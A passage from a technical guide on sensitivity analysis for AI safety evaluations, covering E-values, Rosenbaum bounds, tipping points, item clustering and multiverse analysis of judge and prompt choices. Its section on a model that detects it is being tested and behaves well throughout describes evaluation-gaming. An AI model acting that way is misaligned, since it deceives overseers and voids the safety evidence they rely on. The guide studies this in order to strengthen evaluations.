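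Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that both objections are right. They took the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients and compared users and non-users of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers on later diagnoses of depression, anxiety or stress. They had 14 background variables and assumed, for the purpose of the simulation, that no other confounders existed. They could therefore treat the fully adjusted risk ratio, 1.15, as the truth, hide some of the variables, and see how the methods performed.

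With all 14 variables hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24. The bias was only 7% and the E-value was 1.79, but the actual strengths of the hidden factors were a = 9.93 and b = 261. With these values, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.13 for the true ratio, which does not rule out a large protective effect. After Sjölander and Greenland adjusted for the five most influential variables, the bias fell below 1%, but the lower bound was only 0.70. The bound rose above 1 only after they had adjusted for 11 variables.

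The strengths were so large because a and b compare the most extreme combinations of the hidden variables, and few patients have those combinations. The derivation above assumed p = 1, meaning that everyone in the exposed group has the factor. If a = 10 and b = 261 but only one exposed person in a thousand has the factor, it produces a risk ratio of 1.26/1.026, or about 1.23, compared with the formula's maximum of 9.7.

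So some hidden factors are as strong as the E-value of 1.79, but they don't bias the result enough to justify throwing it away.

VanderWeele and Ding had anticipated part of this in 2017, when they wrote that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain a result but wouldn't necessarily do so, and that a rare one would do less. They also saw an advantage in having analysts report one fixed calculation, because analysts then can't choose flattering values of a and b. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) suggested imagining a version of the hidden variables with fewer categories that would remove all but perhaps 3% of the bias. The extreme combinations then disappear, and a and b shrink. Sjölander and Greenland accept the logic but doubt that anyone can guess the strengths of a simplified version of variables nobody measured. VanderWeele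 replied in 2022 with an article in whose title he asks whether his critics oppose the Cornfield conditions too. The question is fair, since the E-value follows from the same algebra, but the critics object to what readers conclude from the number.

Ding and VanderWeele said the formula gives the tightest possible limit, a property statisticians call sharpness. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, found cases where it doesn't. Suppose that 90% of people are exposed, and that the outcome occurs in 99% of the exposed and 90% of the unexposed. The observed ratio is 1.1. With a = b = 10, the formula allows a true ratio as low as 0.21, but the data alone rule out anything below 0.9. This happens when the outcome and the exposure are common and the assumed confounding is strong. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021)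 offers an alternative whose bounds were tighter in some experiments.

The E-value itself withstands this objection. Sjölander proved that whenever "no effect" is possible under the formula, it is also possible given the data, and concluded that the E-value is "never unnecessarily pessimistic". His work with Greenland two years later doesn't contradict this proof about what is logically possible, because the simulation addresses how large the bias is likely to be.

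Both sides agree on one use of the E-value, which is to check a single known confounder that nobody measured. A developer who worries that early adopters are more cautious can look up or estimate how much more cautious they are and compare that with the E-value. If the worry is about confounders nobody has thought of, the developer has little to compare the E-value with.

### Rosenbaum's bounds for matched pairs

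Rosenbaum developed a different method for studies that compare matched pairs. Suppose a company lets customers choose whether to switch on a new safety filter. It pairs each customer who switched it on with one who didn't, matching on language, country and amount of use. In ten of the pairs, exactly one customer received a harmful answer, and it was always the one without the filter.

If the filter does nothing and the matching is perfect, each customer in such a pair was equally likely to be the one with the filter. The chance that all ten pairs point the same way is (1/2)^10, or 0.1%. But customers who switch on a filter may also ask fewer dangerous questions. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which hidden traits could raise one customer's odds of choosing the filter over those of the other customer in the pair. Then the chance that a pair points towards the filter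 is at most Γ/(1 + Γ), and the worst-case chance for all ten is

[Γ / (1 + Γ)]^10

At Γ = 1 this is the original 0.1%. At Γ = 2 it is 1.7%, and at Γ = 2.86 it reaches 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding is therefore robust to hidden traits that double the odds of choosing the filter, but not to traits that triple them.

Γ limits only the link between the hidden trait and the choice of filter. The calculation assumes that the trait predicts harmful answers as well as any trait could, much as Cornfield assumed that only carriers get cancer. This makes the result cautious, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate b. Γ = 2.86 isn't directly comparable with an E-value, because 2.86 is a ratio of odds and depends on the number of pairs in the study.

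### Worst-case bounds and the ground in between

The economist Charles Manski is known for bounds that place no limit on the hidden factor. The analyst gives every unknown outcome its worst possible value, then its best, and reports the range. Sjölander applies bounds of this kind, which he credits to the epidemiologist James Robins, to an old study of smoking and deaths from all causes.

The study followed 29,105 people in their late sixties for 44 months. In the smoking group, 2,837 of 22,818 people died, compared with 613 of the 6,287 who had never smoked, which gives a risk ratio of 1.28. Nobody knows how many of the smokers would have died if they had never smoked, but the number lies between none and all 22,818. If all of them would have died, and everyone who had never smoked would have survived as a smoker, the true risk ratio is 0.12. Under the opposite assumptions, it is about 14.9.

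This range is useless for deciding whether smoking kills, and collecting more data wouldn't narrow it. When the outcome is yes or no, worst-case bounds on the difference in risk between two groups are always 100 percentage points wide and include zero. This is because nobody can observe the outcome each person would have had in the other group, and the bounds allow it to be either yes or no.

Researchers can also move gradually between assuming no hidden confounding and assuming nothing about it. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter on causal inference, does this with data on 4,642 births. After adjustment, babies whose mothers smoked were about 220 grams lighter. The sensitivity parameter, c, limits how much the probability that a mother smoked could change if the analyst also knew what her baby would have weighed with, or without, smoking. Setting c to 0 assumes there is no hidden confounding.

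| c | Range for the effect of smoking on birth weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | −220 grams |
| 0.026 | −309 to −134 grams |
| 0.051 | −414 to −38 grams |
| 0.077 | −587 to +120 grams |
| 1 | −2,524 to +1,906 grams |

The software calculates a tipping point of c = 0.058. The chapter's text gives it as 0.077, but that is only the first value in its printed output at which the range includes zero. About 19% of the mothers smoked. A hidden factor that changed some mothers' probability of smoking by six percentage points, which is not an outlandish amount, would be enough to put the conclusion in doubt, even though the ordinary p-value is close to zero.

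### Tipping points for missing results

Worst-case bounds are much more useful when only a few outcomes are unknown, as in a clinical trial from which some patients drop out. The FDA guidance that recommends tipping point analysis is the American version of ICH E9(R1), an international guideline that drug regulators and companies agreed on in 2019. The guideline calls for those who run trials to define exactly what effect they are estimating, including how they will treat events such as a patient stopping the drug, and then to examine how far the result depends on the assumptions of the main analysis. It recommends changing assumptions in a structured way, because comparing analyses that differ in several respects at once doesn't show which assumption mattered.

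As an illustration, suppose that a drug improves a symptom score by 3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.2, and that 20% of the patients on the drug dropped out. As in the exercise trial that Morris and colleagues describe, the analysts fill in the missing scores and subtract an amount δ (delta) from each, here in the drug group only. They then take three more steps:

1. Repeat the analysis with larger and larger values of δ. Because 20% of the scores change, the estimated benefit falls by 0.2δ.
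2. Note where the conclusion fails. The benefit stops being statistically significant when it falls below 1.96 × 1.2 = 2.35 points, which happens at δ = 3.2, if the standard error stays the same. It disappears entirely at δ = 15.
3. Ask clinicians whether dropouts could plausibly have done 3.2 points worse than similar patients who stayed.

The last step, judging plausibility, matters most, and no calculation can replace it. A value of 3.2 points may be quite plausible if people left the trial because of side effects, but probably isn't if they left because they moved house.

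AI evaluations have missing results too. Suppose that the judge returned no verdict on 12 of the 520 answers because they were too long or oddly formatted. Leaving them out gives 508 answers, none harmful, and a 95% upper bound of 0.59% on the harm rate. This assumes that the unscored answers are like the others, but whatever stopped the judge from scoring an answer may also make it more likely to be harmful. If all 12 were harmful, the claim would fail, since the observed rate alone would be 2.3% (12/520). The tipping point is two harmful answers, which would raise the upper bound to 1.21%. With only one, the bound would be 0.91% and the claim would still hold. Someone should therefore read all 12, which would take less time than the analysis.

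### Probabilistic bias analysis

A tipping point is hard to use when the true value could lie on either side of it. For example, the developer's range for the detection rate, 50% to 95%, includes the 58% limit. The analyst can then use probabilistic bias analysis, which means giving each sensitivity parameter a probability distribution, drawing values from it many times, correcting the result with each draw, and counting how often the conclusion fails.

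For the 520 prompts, keep that range for the detection rate d, and the earlier range of 0.9 to 1.2 for r, the ratio of harm in use to harm on the test. Treat every value in each range as equally likely. These are invented numbers. One round of the simulation then has four steps:

1. Draw a value of d.
2. Draw a value of r.
3. Draw a flagged rate that is compatible with 0 flags in 520. If all rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that the true flagged rate is above p is (1 − p)^521 after it.
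4. Multiply the flagged rate by r and divide by d to get the harm rate in use.

After many thousands of rounds, about 3% of the simulated harm rates are above 1%, compared with 0.5% if the judge and the test were perfect. The 95th percentile of the simulated rates rises from 0.57% to 0.88%. The claim still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

The simulation is more lenient than a bound. If the developer takes the worst value of each parameter, the upper bound is 0.577% × 1.2 / 0.5, or 1.38%, and the claim fails. The claim passes in the simulation because the developer's assumptions, not the data, make that combination unlikely. If the lowest possible detection rate is 0.3 instead of 0.5, about 7% of the simulated rates are above 1%, and the claim no longer meets the 95% standard. The developer should therefore have evidence for the ranges, such as a hand check of the judge, before running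 the simulation, and should write the ranges down beforehand so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

Epidemiologists use the method to judge whether a hidden confounder is a serious possibility. *The impossible confounder* examines the finding that vaccinated people had 0.08 times the risk of COVID-19. The E-value for that finding would be 24.5. In the paper's simulation, a confounder could be up to 20 times as common among the vaccinated and cut the risk of disease by as much as 99.9%. Even with these generous ranges, the chance that it could explain the finding was 3.9%. An E-value alone doesn't provide this probability. But the 3.9% depends on how likely the analysts considered each value in the ranges, so a reader who disagrees with them needs to rerun the simulation.

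### Matching the method to the assumption

The choice depends mostly on what the developer can supply. If one parameter multiplies or adds to the measured rate, a simple tipping-point analysis is enough. Comparisons between self-selected groups need an E-value or Rosenbaum's method. Simulation is worthwhile only when someone has measured the parameters, at least roughly. If the doubt is about the evaluator's own choices, such as the wording of prompts, the natural method is multiverse analysis, which means rerunning the test under every reasonable choice.

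None of these methods can supply a limit for the rows of the register where the test sets none. If a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, a developer can still draw r from a distribution, but the 520 answers provide no evidence about which distribution to choose.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When it becomes uninformative | AI assumption it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
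| Simple tipping point | One parameter with a known effect on the measured rate | The value at which the claim fails | Nobody can say whether that value is realistic | The judge catches harm; the prompts resemble real use |
| E-value | A risk ratio between two groups, with its confidence limits | How strongly a hidden factor must be linked to both group and outcome | The worry is many unnamed factors, or rare extreme ones | Users of two model versions are otherwise alike |
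| Rosenbaum's Γ | Matched pairs | How uneven the hidden odds of choosing one group can be | A Γ barely above 1 overturns the result | Customers who switch on a safeguard resemble those who don't |
| Worst-case bounds | The lowest and highest possible value of each unknown outcome | A range that must contain the answer | Many outcomes are unknown, as in every comparison of two groups | Unscored answers hide no harm, when there are few of them |
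| Bounds that widen with c | Data on individuals and their measured traits | A range for each value of c, and a tipping point | The range includes zero at very small values of c | Measured traits account for who uses which version |
| Tipping point for missing results | The number of missing results and a way to fill them in | How much worse than the rest they must be | So many are missing that a small difference changes the conclusion | Crashed or unscored test runs resemble the others |
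| Probabilistic bias analysis | A defensible distribution for each parameter | The probability that the claim fails | The distributions are guesses | The judge's detection rate, after a hand check on a small sample |

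## Test the assumption that test items are independent

According to the register, the independence assumption fails when the 520 prompts carry less information than 300 independent ones. This can easily happen when test writers put different poisons or targets into one template, paraphrase or translate one request, or take many questions from one document. The tenth refusal within such a family of related prompts adds less information than the first.

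*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that review scientific papers. The testers planted errors in the papers, often several in one. Errors in the same paper share its style, field and way of explaining things, so a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch the rest.

Items in the same family can still produce different results, however. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested several models on the same 300 requests, each in seven forms. One model, Gemma 2 9B, gave harmful answers to 12% of the requests in their baseline form but to only 0.33% in another. The extra forms add information, but they don't turn 300 requests into 2,100 independent ones, so the researchers kept all the answers to each request together when they calculated margins of error.

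### The design effect and its tipping point

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this loss of information in 1965, the design effect. Suppose that every family has m items and that the results of any two items in a family have a correlation of r. At r = 0 the items are independent, and at r = 1 the whole family stands or falls together. If each result has variance v, the total for a family has m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of rv, which add up to mv[1 + (m − 1)r]. Independent items would give mv. So

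design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here r is the sensitivity parameter. The table applies the formula to the earlier illustration, where the 520 prompts fall into 52 families of ten, and uses the resulting effective sample size in the rule of three.

| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.58% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 359 | 0.84% |
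| 0.08 | 1.72 | 302 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 141 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.8% |

The claim holds if the design effect is at most the safety margin of 1.73. This requires (m − 1)r to be at most 0.73, so the tipping point for families of ten is r = 0.08. It would be 0.73 for pairs of prompts and 0.04 for families of 20.

Clustering among test items adds more uncertainty to a test with no observed failures than to an ordinary average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval widens with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22.5% wider. The rule of three, which applies when no failures are observed, divides by the sample size itself, so the same design effect raises the upper bound on the failure rate by 50%.

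Real families also differ in size. The 406 test items in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) came from 34 documents, with a median of 6 items per document and a maximum of 63. When sizes differ, the formula should use the mean family size weighted by size, which is the sum of the squared sizes divided by n. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of one family of 100 and 42 families of ten, with r = 0.05. The ordinary mean size of 12.1 gives an upper bound of 0.90%, while the weighted mean of 27.3 gives 1.34%. A developer who used the ordinary mean would wrongly conclude that the claim holds.

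Using an effective sample size in the rule of three is an approximation, because the design effect describes variance, while the rule of three uses the probability of seeing no flags. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate and r determines how much those rates vary. For 52 families of ten with r = 0.3, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. Its tipping point for r is about 0.17 instead of 0.08.

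The design effect gives the more cautious answer because it comes close to the worst case for a given r, provided that the families are independent of one another. If N is the number of flagged answers in a family, the chance of at least one flag is never less than the square of N's average divided by the average of N². For a small harm rate p, this minimum is about mp / [1 + (m − 1)r], which is the value that the design effect implies. If r is between 0.08 and 0.17, the claim may or may not hold, depending on how the harm rates vary between families, so a cautious developer would use 0.08 as the limit.

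### How strongly real test items are related

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors into AI evaluation from the social sciences. The method doesn't need a value for r or families of equal size. It starts with the square of the ordinary standard error. For every ordered pair of questions in the same family, it then multiplies the two questions' distances from the average score, adds up the products, divides by n² and adds the result:

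clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The error grows when two questions in the same family both score above the average or both score below it. Miller calls the result a "sliding scale" between treating each question as a separate observation and treating each family as a single observation.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, tried the method on the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of math problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects.

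Later researchers found both stronger and weaker clustering. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules and calculated an effective sample size of about 130. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times, and the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. The table combines these results. For the first four tests, r is a rough estimate based on the design effect and the average family size.

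| Test | Items | Families | Design effect | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| DiagnosticIQ | 6,690 | 118 rules | 51 | 0.9 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 prompts | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (median pair of models) | about 12,000 | 14 subjects | 1.9 | 0.001 |

MGSM has the same structure as the running example, with ten versions of each item. Its r of 0.28 would put the upper bound for the 520 prompts at about 2%, twice the claimed limit. This comparison is only suggestive, since MGSM measures mathematical ability, and refusals may cluster more or less strongly than correct answers do. In MMLU-Pro, where families have about 859 members, a correlation of 0.001 can nearly double the variance. The design effect reached 31.5 for one pair of models whose difference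 was concentrated in a few subjects.

Clustering doesn't always matter. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI judges, regrouped its items into families that shared a source document or topic, and no conclusion changed. The families had only two to five members on average. Evaluators can easily overlook families, though. An earlier version of the study's analysis inferred them from the items' names and treated two of the four tasks as having none. A developer should therefore group the 520 prompts by how they were made, using the templates and generation logs.

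Clustered standard errors also have limits. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores and found that on small tests, Miller's clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each family its own success rate. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 families as the usual minimum for clustered errors, which the running example barely meets. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing Miller's formula with a model that assumes one correlation for all families, since a disagreement can mean that questions in some families are much more closely related than in others.

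*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that a test with one source per category cannot show how much sources differ. If a single AI model wrote all 520 prompts, the 52 families share one author, and no analysis of them can show how the tested model would respond to prompts from another author.

### Estimating r when no answer was flagged

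None of these methods can estimate r from the 520 answers, because every answer scores zero. Each answer therefore equals the average, and Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that ordinary confidence intervals also shrink to zero width in this case. Resampling families at random and recalculating, as many evaluators do, doesn't help either, because every new sample also contains only zeros.

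When a survey finds no cases, the effective sample size is undefined. The US National Center for Health Statistics tells analysts to use the full sample size instead and send the estimate to a reviewer (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). Using the full sample size sets r to zero, which is the most favourable choice possible for the developer, so the reviewer would still need a value of r from elsewhere.

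An earlier version of the same model is a good place to look, if it failed some of the prompts. Let p be the share of its answers that the judge flagged. Then

r = (share of same-family pairs with both answers flagged − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose the judge flagged 26 of the earlier version's 520 answers, so p = 5%. Each family of ten contains 45 pairs, so the 52 families contain 2,340 pairs in all. If the flags fall two each in 13 families, 13 pairs have both answers flagged, and r = 0.064. The upper bound for the new version is then 0.91%, and the claim holds. If the same 26 flags instead fall four each in five families and one each in six others, 30 pairs have both answers flagged, and r = 0.22. The bound is then 1.7%, and the claim fails.

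The estimate is fragile, since in the first case two more double-flagged pairs would raise r to 0.082, just past the tipping point. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide for medical researchers, says that estimates of this correlation are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters. It also says that for yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation depends on how common the outcome is. According to *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications in pregnancy, the correlation tends to rise as the outcome becomes more common. A value borrowed from a model that fails more often may therefore be too high, which is safer than being too low.

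The developer should also check how a published r was calculated, because the design effect requires one calculated directly from the yes-or-no results. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that for clinical events, correlations from a logistic model were much larger than those calculated directly.

An unrelated model may be a poor substitute for an earlier version of the same model. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports results for seven models on 6,000 prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful answers from all three models in Google's Gemma family and from no others. Models from one developer can evidently share weaknesses that other models lack, so their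 failures may also cluster differently from those of other models.

### What Kaur says a clean test can prove

An upper bound excludes high harm rates, but it doesn't show how far a clean test should change someone's mind. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some unacceptable value p, or that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

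likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds that the rate is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly 14. For p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds hardly change. The table gives the results for 520 prompts, with Kaur's figures converted from bits into factors.

| Unacceptable rate p | Chance of a clean test at that rate | Effect of a clean test on the odds | Effect of exactly one flag on the odds |
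|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Divides them by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | Divides them by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | Divides them by 1.30 | Multiplies them by 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | Divides them by 1.003 | Multiplies them by 1.99 |

Kaur calculates that a clean test and a single flag carry equal weight when p is 0.133%. At higher rates the clean test carries more. But Kaur acknowledges that above 0.267% a single flag is also evidence of the lower rate. At p = 1%, for example, we would expect about five flags, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. The clean test therefore outweighs a flag that is evidence of the higher rate only when p is between 0.133% and 0.267%, so the result supports benchmarks less than it seems to.

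The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / p

Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when p is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur would set τ by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, τ should be 0.01. A clean test then needs 915 prompts when p is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

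The formula also gives the rarest harm that a test of a given size can provide useful evidence about. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and a halving of the odds as the smallest useful change. The boundary is then about 0.0014%, or one harmful answer in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a clean result on a benchmark of that size wouldn't halve the odds. Comparing p with zero instead of p/2 would lower the boundary only to about 0.0007%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, but argues that if one is, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

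### Which of these results depend on independence

Each of these formulas raises the probability for a single prompt to the power n, which is valid only if the prompts are independent. Kaur states this condition in both of the paper's main theorems. One is that a feasible benchmark is adequate for harms above the boundary, and the other is that no feasible benchmark is informative about harms below it.

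The reassuring theorem depends on independence, while positive correlation only makes the discouraging one apply to more harms. With families of ten and r = 0.3, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 141 independent ones. A clean test then halves the odds that the harm rate is 1%, whereas Kaur's formula divides them by nearly 14. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass about 24% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent. The discouraging theorem's boundary rises from one harmful answer in 72,000 to about one in 19,500.

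To reach an effective sample size of 300, the developer would need 300 unrelated prompts or, if r stays at 0.3, 111 families of ten. Writing more paraphrases for the same 52 families wouldn't be enough, because at that r the effective sample size can't exceed 52 / 0.3, or about 173.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who observed that even the "sample size" is ambiguous for a test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 samples per question. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Without that number,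 readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters for claims about use because users receive responses.

Kaur counts a whole campaign of adaptive attacks, in which a tester bases each attempt on the last, as one trial. Even a hundred connected attempts are one trial, and a second trial would need a fresh start with a different tester or random seed. One trial can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much.

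### One strategy for the whole test

Kaur also considers a model that detects that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the entire test. All 520 answers then follow from one choice. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the answers can carry no more information about the model's safety than that choice does. Suppose a safe model always passes and an unsafe one has a 90% chance of choosing to behave well throughout the test. A clean test can then lower the odds that the model is unsafe by at most 10%, however many prompts it contains. In design-effect terms, the test is one family with r = 1, so its effective sample size is 1 and its exact upper bound is 95%.

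Engineers who test safety-critical software have studied the same problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If the tests are completely dependent, software with a failure rate of p has a probability of 1 − p of passing all of them, however many there are. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the tests are positively dependent. As the software passes more tests, the assessor's cautious confidence in it rises and then falls towards zero.

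A simplified example shows why. Suppose a developer assigns a 90% probability to a harm rate of 0.1% with independent prompts, 5% to a harm rate of 5% with independent prompts, and 5% to a harm rate of 5% with perfectly correlated prompts, meaning that the model answers either all of them harmfully or none. The developer's confidence in the 0.1% rate rises to 94% after 100 harmless answers, then falls to 92% after 520 and 9% after 5,200. A model with a 0.1% harm rate and independent prompts would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 5,200, so perfectly correlated prompts better explain seeing none.

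The fall in confidence depends on the developer ruling out a harm rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the independence assumption does much less damage if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. Their paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that without that allowance, a few failures can be more reassuring than none. In the illustration, five flags scattered among 5,200 answers would show that the prompts don't all pass or fail together, and the developer could again be confident that the harm rate is low.

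## Vary the evaluator's choices of prompt, scaffold and judge

A developer who runs the 520 prompts has to decide what system prompt to give the model, whether to let it answer once or over several turns, what software to put around it, which judge to use and how to word the judge's instructions. Another competent evaluator could choose differently and get a different result from the same model. The upper bound of 0.577% doesn't include this variation because it accounts only for chance.

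Multiverse analysis means running the evaluation with every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Each combination is called a specification. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and shows the choices behind each one underneath.

### Run every defensible version

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied the method to a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Four letters to the journal had proposed other analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind the original analysis, such as which storms to drop as outliers, and combined the reasonable options into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically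 significant. Readers could see that the finding was fragile without deciding which critics were right.

The steps for an AI evaluation are similar:

1. Fix the claim and the result that would defeat it. With 520 prompts, the 1% claim survives one flagged answer but not two.
2. List each choice and the options that someone could defend. A useful test is whether a reviewer would accept the option if it were the only one used.
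3. Remove near-duplicates, combinations that don't work together, and options that measure something else. Record the reasons.
4. Publish the list, and the rule for summarising the results, before looking at any results.
5. Run every specification, or a random sample if there are too many.
6. Rerun one specification several times to see how far the result moves when no choice has changed.
7. Show all the results and identify the choices that move them.

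Step 3 needs the most judgment. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, separates defensible options from equivalent ones. For example, one judge might flag every answer that isn't a refusal, while another flags only answers that give usable help with something dangerous. Both are defensible, but they measure different things, and putting their results in one spread makes a result look fragile when only the question has changed. The software around the model raises the same problem. If the developer sells the model inside one particular product, a test inside different software tests a different system, and its result belongs in a separate report.

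Suppose the developer chooses three system prompts, two conversation formats, two judge models and four wordings of the judge's instructions, which makes 48 specifications. Only the system prompts and formats require new answers, so the tested model produces six sets of 520, or 3,120 answers. Each judge model then scores every answer under all four wordings, for a total of 24,960 judgments.

If 46 of the 48 specifications pass, that doesn't mean the claim has a 96% chance of being true, because the 48 are not a random sample and the developer could raise the share by adding five near-copies of a lenient judge. This is one reason why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications. A cautious rule would require the claim to hold in all 48, but a true claim could then fail by chance. A model with a true flagged rate of 0.1% has about a 45% chance of getting two or more flags in at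 least one of six separate sets of answers. The developer should therefore plan in advance to rerun any failing specification with more prompts.

Unless evaluators plan beforehand which prompts, scaffolds and judges to use, they can always find a reason to prefer the lenient ones after seeing the results. Researchers often guard against this by registering a single analysis in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues object that this commits researchers blindly to whatever conclusion that analysis gives, and suggest registering the whole specification curve instead.

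### Twelve wordings for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public test of harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then scored every answer under twelve sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and they either gave the judge an expert persona or did not. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

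Across the twelve instructions, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from phrasing. Among instructions with the same structure and the same choice about the persona, its rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% under all twelve.

The result for MiniMax M2 is closest to the running example. The judge flagged none of the model's answers under one wording and 4.2% of the same answers under another. A test of 400 items with none flagged gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, so a developer who happened to use the first wording could have claimed a harm rate below 1%.

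The type of harm also mattered. The rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for up to 10 of the roughly 12 points between the strictest and most lenient wordings, averaged over the six models. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points and the rate for cybercrime by 3.5, but even these shifts are several times larger than a 1% limit. The rate for harassment did not move, which is weak evidence of stability because the judge flagged almost nothing in that category under any wording.

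The models' rankings changed less across wordings than the rates did. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every wording. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's position as the safest model as stable, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 reversed between at least two wordings in about half of the random resamples of the test items.

Zhang found that the harmful rate on HarmBench depends on the exact wording of the judge's instructions. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate.

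### The software around the model

Many products run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or splits its task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with no scaffold and with three common ones. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

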